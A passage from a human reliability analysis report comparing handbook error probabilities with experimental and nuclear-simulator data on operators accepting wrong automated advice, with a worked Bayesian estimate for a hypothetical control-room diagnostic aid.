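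Several of these descriptions could fit the operator's check. An analyst would get a value of 100% by classing it as complex diagnosis, but 3% by classing it as following a procedure.

The lowest value is the only one that mentions automation, but it is for cases where the automated system interprets the situation accurately. It covers errors in acting on good information, so it can't be used for the chance that someone accepts bad information. An analyst who overlooked the word "accurately" would estimate that operators accept about one in 5,000 wrong diagnoses.

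HEART also has no multiplier that obviously covers how a reliable aid affects attention. Bell and Williams give boredom a multiplier of about 1.4, so an analyst who treated poor monitoring of automation as boredom would raise the error rate by at most 40%. But students in Skitka's first experiment missed the unannounced events almost 14 times as often with the aid as without it.

Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers and abstracts for evidence on the multipliers and found 180 that met their standards, which included at least ten people per condition and usable counts of errors. They recommend keeping 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, revising six, and adding two new ones for distraction and time of day. None of the changes concerns automated advice. The unchanged conditions include some for which they found no new evidence either way, so being left unchanged does not mean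 that a multiplier was confirmed.

### How often nuclear operators correct their errors

The standard values can be tested against data from trained staff in nuclear plant simulators. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), an Idaho National Laboratory report to the NRC, gives data on how often Korean operators corrected their errors in training. The licensed operators worked in crews in simulators that reproduce a full control room. The digital control room data come from 165 training runs between 2017 and 2019. An error counted as corrected whether the operator noticed it alone or a colleague pointed it out.

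| Activity | Errors left uncorrected, analogue control rooms | Errors left uncorrected, digital control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 65% (11 of 17) | 44% (12 of 27) |
| Interpreting the situation | 75% (6 of 8) | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Planning the response and giving instructions | 72% (60 of 83) | 73% (106 of 146) |
| Carrying out actions | 55% (11 of 20) | 87% (67 of 77) |
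| All | 69% (88 of 128) | 74% (186 of 251) |

The operators in the digital control rooms made only 27 errors in about 22,800 opportunities when gathering information, or 0.12%, but they left 44% of them uncorrected. Using the 0.12% error rate for reading instruments as the chance of a failed check would therefore understate that chance by a factor of more than 300. The few errors that careful people make are probably also the hardest for them to notice.

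The 74% probably overstates how often a designated checker would fail. Park and colleagues count every error as an opportunity for correction, whether or not anyone had the job of checking that step. Some errors may also have been too minor to be worth correcting, or the training run may have ended before anyone could correct them.

A second data set in the same report covers people working alone, so it measures only how well they catch their own errors. Thirty-six licensed operators and 36 nuclear engineering students used two simplified simulators. The operators left 77% of their errors uncorrected on the simpler one (40 of 52) and 89% on the more complex one (24 of 27). The students left 91% uncorrected on the simpler one (62 of 68) and 100% on the more complex one (all 82).

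Standard methods give far more credit for checking than the simulator data support. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009) dates one of them, the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, to 1992. This method multiplies the error probability by 0.1 if operators review their own work and by 0.5 if an extra crew member is present. Based on the simulator data, the multiplier for self-review would be about 0.8 or 0.9. An analyst who used 0.1 instead would understate the chance of an uncorrected error by a factor of eight or nine.

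The credit for an extra crew member fits the data better, but only for gathering information. In that activity, operators working alone on the more complex simulator left 92% of their errors uncorrected and crews in the digital control rooms left 44%, a ratio of 0.48 compared with the standard 0.5. The ratio is 0.87 for planning the response and 0.98 for carrying out actions, where colleagues caught almost nothing extra. These ratios are rough because they compare different simulators and the 92% comes from only 12 errors. Park and colleagues conclude that multiplying by credits is reasonable but that the values may need adjusting, which seems too mild for the self-review credit.

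HEART, however, has a condition that multiplies the error probability by 1.2 for each team member beyond the number the task needs. Bell and Williams raised this factor from 1.03 on the basis of three studies, the newest of which found that people failed a driving test 1.29 times as often with another learner in the car. The other learner was not there to check the driver, but a second operator who has not been asked to check anything is in a similar position. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, which is another reason to be careful about lowering an error estimate because a second person is present.

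The timing of the corrections suggests that returning to a task or a related system helps operators catch errors. On the more complex simulator, operators working alone corrected only three errors. They noticed none of these straight away, and corrected each one because the procedure brought them back to the same task or a related system. If a procedure never returns to a reading that an automated aid has wrongly marked as normal, the operator may have no second chance to catch the error.

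### Side by side

The table compares the standard values with observed rates. The last column shows how often people erred on the same task without an aid, where researchers measured it.

| Source | Error to be caught | Who was checking | Share not caught | Without an aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP, as usually quoted | Another person's, with written materials | Plant staff | 10% (range 2% to 50%) | Not applicable |
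| Cause-Based Decision Tree | One's own | Plant operators | 10% | Not applicable |
| HEART, worked estimate | Aid's wrong diagnosis | Control-room operator | 21% | Not applicable |
| Park and colleagues, crews | Crew's own | Licensed operators | 74% | Not applicable |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Aid's wrong diagnosis | Engineering students | 43% | 7% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier failure | Aid's wrong diagnosis | Engineering students | 20% | Not measured |
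| Skitka, first experiment | Event the aid missed | Undergraduates | 41% | 3% |
| Mosier and colleagues (1998) | Event the automation missed | Airline pilots | 55% | Not measured |
| Lyell and colleagues | Dangerous drug with no alert | Medical students | 78% | 49% |
| Bae and colleagues | Computer's false heart diagnosis | Hospital doctors | 15% | Not measured |
| Bogun and colleagues | Computer's false heart diagnosis | Hospital doctors | 24% | Not measured |
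| Lindow and colleagues | Computer's false heart diagnosis | Primary care doctors | 47% | Not measured |

Six of the eight rates for wrong aids fall within THERP's range of 2% to 50%, so the handbook isn't badly wrong. But all eight are above its central value of 10%, which suggests that 10% is too low for this kind of check.

### Which explanations fit

The experiments count only cases in which the aid was wrong, and THERP's checker table likewise gives the chance of missing an error that someone has already made. Since both rates are conditional on an error being present, the common explanation that handbook values cover ordinary work can't account for the observed rates being higher than THERP's. Many HEART values, however, do cover ordinary work.

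The credibility of the wrong advice can explain the difference. In the first experiments by Manzey and by Skitka, students without an aid erred less than 10% of the time, so the evidence was clear enough for people who had to rely on it. Students with a trusted aid erred more than 40% of the time when it was wrong or failed to flag a problem. This explanation is the best supported because the comparison group in both experiments did the same task, although Manzey's comparison group was small.

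Hard cases explain much of the gap in medicine. Even without software, medical students missed about half of the dangerous drugs, and mammogram readers missed about half of the cancers that the software left unmarked. A 10% miss rate is unrealistic for cases like these, with or without an aid. Hard cases can't explain the results from Skitka and Manzey, because unaided people rarely went wrong in those studies.

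The experiments also relied heavily on novices, but inexperience explains only part of the high rates. Training lowers them, though not to 10%. Licensed operators left 77% and 89% of their own errors uncorrected, only 14 and 11 percentage points less than the students on the same simulators. The airline pilots missed 55% of the events that their automation failed to handle or announce.

The effect of the handbooks' age is harder to judge. Boring (2014) points out in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* that THERP's table for errors in checking displays has seven entries for analogue meters and one for digital indicators. He found that none of the methods commonly used in the American nuclear industry had been designed for digital control rooms. Yet crews left 74% of their errors uncorrected in digital control rooms and 69% in analogue ones, a difference that could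 easily be chance. The switch from dials to screens can't by itself explain why the standard values are too low.

It may still matter for particular tasks. The rise from 55% to 87% for carrying out actions is unlikely to be due to chance, although the plants and training scenarios also differed. Checking can also take more effort on a screen. *HRA of digital control rooms* (Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling) describes research at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which busy operators cut back on searching through displays and so failed to retrieve information they might have needed. An operator has more reason to skip verifying a diagnosis if it means opening three screens rather than glancing at three dials.

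The more serious problem with the old tables is that they were written for people checking other people's work, and newer methods inherited their numbers. Boring notes that SPAR-H, a widely used method from 2005, takes its error probabilities from THERP. If the two methods give a similar probability for a failed check, their agreement is not independent evidence that the probability is right.

### What newer methods and data offer

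The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method can represent both errors but has no ready-made value for either. In *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, Xing and Chang break each of the method's five functions into smaller steps. Someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis fails at the step of verifying and revising their understanding, while most omission errors occur at the step of choosing and attending to sources of information. The method's 20 influencing factors include system transparency, information reliability, familiarity of the situation, and multitasking.

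Xing and Chang tried the method on two events adapted from real ones, in which staff were maintaining or operating digital equipment. They argue that on-screen controls remove the feedback people get from seeing and touching a physical switch, and make checks by colleagues less effective or impossible. The Korean data on carrying out actions fit this argument. But neither event involved someone checking an aid's advice, and the descriptions were too general for Xing and Chang to assess many of the factors. Their paper shows that an analyst can describe these errors in IDHEAS-ECA, but not that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

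The NRC plans to expand IDHEAS-DATA, the collection behind the method, as new data become available. For this purpose, the most useful additions would be experiments that measured error rates both with a wrong aid and with no aid.

Park and colleagues also tested whether automation itself increases errors. Operators and students started up a simulated reactor, using automatic controls for some tasks and manual controls for others. They estimated that the error probability on automated tasks was 2.7 times that on manual tasks for all participants combined, and 4.1 times for students. For licensed operators it was 1.7 times, an increase that was not statistically significant. The other two results were significant only at the 90% level, a lenient standard.

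The size of the effect is also uncertain. The report calls these figures regression coefficients but interprets them as multipliers. If they are raw coefficients from a logistic regression, the 2.7 would mean that automation multiplied the odds of an error by about 14. A multiplier of 2.7 is more plausible, because the correlation between automation and errors was only 0.07.

None of these multipliers can be applied to a commission error, because the reactor's automation was not giving wrong advice. Many students set the automatic control rods to raise the power and then stopped watching the core temperature, which they had to keep below 399°C to prevent an automatic shutdown. This lapse resembles the loss of attention behind many omission errors, but the automation was doing its own task correctly and the students neglected a different one.

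*Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) suggests fitting AI into factors that existing methods already have. An analyst could treat it as part of the equipment's design, as a source of complexity, as something that staff need training for, or perhaps one day as a member of the team. This is easy to do, but nobody set the multipliers for those factors with AI in mind. The choice of factor also affects the result. An AI with a clear, well-designed display would get a favourable rating as equipment, although a polished display may make its wrong advice more convincing.

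Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors made for AI, or simulation-based methods that follow how people's behaviour changes over time. They also warn that analysts can easily be too optimistic about people who almost never need to act but must take over when the system fails. If an AI continues to learn while in use, its mistakes and its users' habits may both have changed by the time the analysis is finished.

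## How can an analyst estimate the probabilities for a particular job?

The standard methods have no ready-made value for either error, so an analyst has to estimate both from experiments. The work has five steps: define the event, choose the closest experiments, turn their counts into a rate with an interval, adjust that rate for differences between the experiments and the job, and multiply it by how often the aid is wrong. The example used here is an invented control-room aid that names the cause of faults in the plant and is wrong about one fault in 200.

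### The event and the closest experiments

The definition of the event should include any time limit the job has, because the limit can change the number of failures counted. *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, by Groth, Smith and colleagues, uses results from four crews who faced a ruptured steam generator tube in an American training simulator. One crew failed to isolate the damaged generator and control its pressure before a relief valve opened, a failure rate of 25%. If success also required finishing within 40 minutes, three of the same four crews failed, a rate of 75%.

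For the control-room aid, a usable event would be "the operator orders a wrong repair after the aid names the wrong cause, and does not reverse the order within ten minutes."

The experiment that best matches a job is one in which people could make the same error, with the same kind of output from the aid and similar competing duties. The evidence against the aid should also be about as clear as it is in the job, and the best guide to its clarity is how often people err without the aid. If unaided operators misdiagnose 3% of faults, an experiment in which unaided people were wrong half the time is a poor match, even if its participants were professionals. For those operators, the best match is the life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used, where unaided students misdiagnosed 7% of the faults that the aid misdiagnosed.

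### A rate with an interval

A simple estimate that also works when nobody made an error is:

estimated rate = (errors + 0.5) ÷ (opportunities + 1)

In the Korean simulator data, for example, licensed operators made no errors in 12 diagnoses. Park and colleagues estimate the operators' error rate at 3.8%, with a 5% chance that it is above 14.5%. Twelve diagnoses are too few to justify entering an error probability of zero.

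In one of Manzey's two experiments, the wrong diagnosis misled 18 of 42 students. In the other, it misled 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. Pooling these results gives 27 of 86, or 31%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 42%. The 43% found in one experiment is just above that range. The interval is too narrow to describe what might happen in a new setting because it accounts for chance in who took part but not for differences between experiments.

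The spread between experiments is a better guide. Groups of students using this simulation accepted their first wrong diagnosis at rates from 14% to 75%, so the analyst might start near the middle, at 45%. Multiplying by 0.75 for trained operators gives 34%, and varying that factor over its plausible range of 0.4 to 1 gives 18% to 45%. But operators at work may never have seen the aid fail, so the analyst raises the top of the range a little and estimates a probability of 0.35, with a range from 0.2 to 0.5. Another analyst could reasonably choose 0.3 or 0.4.

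### Updating the rate with a beta distribution

If the plant later tests its own operators, the analyst can combine the results with this estimate by Bayesian updating. The estimate before the test is called the prior, and the revised one is called the posterior. For an error rate, the usual prior is a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They work like counts of past errors and past successes:

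mean rate = α ÷ (α + β)

After a test, the analyst adds the new errors to α and the new successes to β. The larger α + β is to begin with, the less the new results move the mean. (The formula with the added halves is the same calculation, starting from α = 0.5 and β = 0.5.)

Groth and colleagues take their priors from SPAR-H and set α to 0.5 in each, equivalent to half an observed error. The SPAR-H estimate of the chance of failure in the tube rupture was 16.7%, so β is 2.5. One failure among the four crews raises α to 1.5 and β to 5.5, which raises the mean to 21%. Three failures instead of one would raise it to 50%.

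For an easier scenario, SPAR-H gave a failure probability of 0.001, and all four crews succeeded. This is very weak evidence for the method, although Groth and colleagues argue that it adds to the method's credibility. Even if the true failure rate were 5%, 50 times the estimate, all four crews would succeed 81% of the time.

For the control-room aid, α = 13 and β = 24 give a mean of 35% and a 95% range from about 21% to 51%. This prior has the weight of 37 observations, fewer than the 86 students in the experiments, because students operating a simulated spacecraft provide only indirect evidence about plant operators. Suppose 20 operators are each shown one deliberately wrong diagnosis, and four accept it. The posterior then has α = 17 and β = 40, which give a mean of 30% and a range from about 19% to 42%. A prior with the weight of half an error would have put the mean at 21%, so the analyst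 should report how much weight the prior had.

### Six errors by one person

Updating treats each new result as independent evidence. That is reasonable if every result comes from a different person, but one person's errors tend to be correlated.

The commission errors in Skitka's first experiment show how much difference this makes. Each of 39 students received six wrong directives, so there were 234 opportunities to make such an error.

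| Wrong directives followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 2.6% | 5.1% | 17.9% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |

The mean is 3.92 out of six, a rate of 65%. If every student had the same 65% chance of following each directive, the variance of their scores would be 6 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 1.4. The variance in the table is about 2.9, roughly 2.1 times as large. Dividing the 234 opportunities by that ratio gives their real weight:

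effective opportunities = 234 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 110

With 110 independent opportunities, the 95% interval for the average rate is about 56% to 74%. Treating all 234 as independent would give 59% to 72%, which is too narrow. An analyst who uses these data in a beta prior should enter about 72 errors and 38 successes, instead of 153 and 81, before reducing those counts further for differences between the students and the job.

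Skitka's second experiment gave similar results. The variance was about 2.4 times as large as expected for commission errors and 2.6 times for omission errors. The different instructions she gave her groups explain little of the excess for commission errors, since the ratio within groups still averaged about 2.3.

The beta-binomial model describes this pattern. Each person has their own error rate, those rates follow a beta distribution, and each person's errors are independent given their own rate. The variance of the number of errors in n opportunities is then:

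variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here p is the average rate, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (always the same). For the first experiment, ρ is about 0.23. Under the model, the middle 80% of students had personal rates between about 32% and 93%. The expected number of students following all six directives is between eight and nine, and nine did.

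Each additional test of the same person therefore adds less information. With ρ at 0.23, six opportunities per person provide about as much information as 2.8 independent ones, and the limit is about 4.4 however many times each person is tested.

The same problem arises with crews in control-room simulators. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, generated artificial results in which the true error rate varied between crews and situations, mostly from 2.5% to 10%. From 11 failures in 200 tasks, the usual pooled calculation gave a 90% range of 3.2% to 8.3%. Their model, which allows for this variation, gave 0.3% to 13.8%.

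The pooled range describes the average rate fairly well but is too narrow for a single crew, while the wider range overstates the real spread. Each crew in these data did a task only once. If a third of crews fail, every crew might have a one-third chance of failing, or a third of them might always fail, and an analyst can't tell which from one result per crew. The width of the wider range must therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

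### The control-room aid, branch by branch

The chance that an operator acts on the aid's wrong advice is 0.005 × 0.35, or 0.00175 per fault, with a range from 0.001 to 0.0025. An analyst who assumed that operators catch the aid's mistakes as reliably as they handle faults without the aid would get about 0.00025, which is too low by a factor of seven.

A complete estimate needs two more branches, whose numbers are also invented. Suppose the aid says nothing about one fault in 500, and operators reject a correct diagnosis and order a wrong repair 0.5% of the time. Without the aid, operators overlook 2% of faults and misdiagnose 3% of those they notice, so they fail on 4.9% of all faults. When the aid is silent, adding the excess of 38 percentage points from Skitka's first experiment to the 2% gives an omission rate of 40%.

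| What the aid does | Share of faults | Human error rate | Errors per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong cause | 0.005 | 0.35 (0.2 to 0.5) | 0.00175 (0.001 to 0.0025) |
| Misses the fault | 0.002 | 0.40 (0.2 to 0.6) | 0.0008 (0.0004 to 0.0012) |
| Names the right cause | 0.993 | 0.005 (0.001 to 0.01) | 0.0050 (0.0010 to 0.0099) |
| Total with the aid | 1 | | 0.0075 |
| Total without the aid | 1 | | 0.049 |

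(Operators who notice a fault that the aid missed may still misdiagnose it, but that adds only about 0.00004.)

With these numbers, the aid prevents about 85% of failures. This estimate barely depends on the disputed commission rate. Even if operators accepted every wrong diagnosis, the total probability of failure would rise only to about 0.011. The override error is the largest branch. Its rate is one-seventieth of the commission rate, but operators have about 200 times as many chances to make it.

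The analyst should still keep the branches apart, because their consequences differ. Adding the low ends together and the high ends together gives a total between 0.0024 and 0.0136. This range is somewhat too wide, because the three rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. Drawing each rate at random from its own distribution many times, and adding up the results each time, gives a more realistic range.

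The aid's failure rate may be the least certain number in the calculation. If "once in 200" comes from a test in which the aid misdiagnosed 5 of 1,000 faults, the 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%. The upper limit is about seven times the lower, compared with 2.5 times for the human error rate. Testing the aid on more recorded faults would narrow the interval and would not require operators.

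### Are the adjustments too subjective?

The factor of 0.75 for trained operators came from a few experiments and a good deal of judgement. Standard methods also rely heavily on expert judgement, according to Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018) in *A framework for using SACADA to enhance the qualitative and quantitative basis*. SACADA, the NRC's collection of simulator results, is one attempt to reduce that reliance. Greco and colleagues find that most methods also take their uncertainty ranges from experts, with HEART the exception.

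An analyst who leaves the rate unadjusted is still assuming a factor of exactly 1. It is better to write down each factor with its range and reason, then check whether any value in the range would change the decision. In the control-room case, no value would change the decision to use the aid. *A Bayesian two-stage approach to integrate simulator data and expert judgment* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2023) proposes a formal way to combine the two sources so that others can trace how each affected the result. This lets a later analyst replace a judgement when data arrive, though it doesn't make the judgement accurate.

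### Does one number hide too much?

Skitka's students differed too much for a single rate of 65% to describe most of them well. Standard methods also obscure such differences. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021) note in *Crew performance variability in human error probability quantification* that current models represent differences between crews only implicitly, through their uncertainty ranges.

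The average error rate is the right probability for one failure of the aid and a randomly chosen operator, however much people differ. When the same person meets several failures, using the average and treating the errors as independent understates the chance that the person errs every time. At an average rate of 65%, the chance that one student follows both of two wrong directives is 48% in the beta-binomial model, compared with 43% if the errors were independent. The chance of following all six of six wrong directives is 22%, compared with 8%. The beta-binomial is therefore the better model for repeated failures in one shift.

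The general average can also be a poor estimate for a small workplace. If five operators varied as much as Skitka's students, their average could easily be 20 percentage points above or below it.

### Planting failures in a simulator

When the evidence is weak, the most direct remedy is to test the people who do the job. During ordinary simulator training, the plant can have the aid give one wrong diagnosis after many correct ones, while the other readings show the true cause. Some operators should face the same fault without the aid to provide a baseline, and others should face a fault that the aid fails to report. Instructors should explain the deliberate failure afterwards, and operators who have finished should not warn those who have yet to take the test.

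For an error rate near 35%, testing about 90 operators with one failure each would give a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 20 operators, the margin would be about 21 points. If the operators vary as much as Skitka's students, 31 operators with six failures each would give the same precision as 90 with one failure each. But the first-failure effect could make the error rates measured on later failures too low. Using one failure per person is the better way to test a reliable aid, although it can't show how much operators differ.

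Measuring the rate of rare errors takes far more data. In Greco's artificial results for an error rate of about 0.5%, the top of the range was still 37 times the bottom after 1,000 tasks. A planted trial is therefore a poor way to measure the override rate in the control-room case. Records from the plant would be more useful, because correct diagnoses are common and engineers can usually work out afterwards what the fault was.

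People may also behave differently in a simulator. Groth and colleagues reply that operators will respond the same way in a simulator as in a real event if the conditions are the same. That is plausible for conditions a simulator can reproduce, such as poor procedures or too little time. It is less convincing for an aid that almost never fails, because operators in training expect something to go wrong and may check the aid more than they would in normal work. The measured commission and omission rates would then be too low. Including the failure in a session that seems to be about something else would reduce this bias, but probably not remove it.
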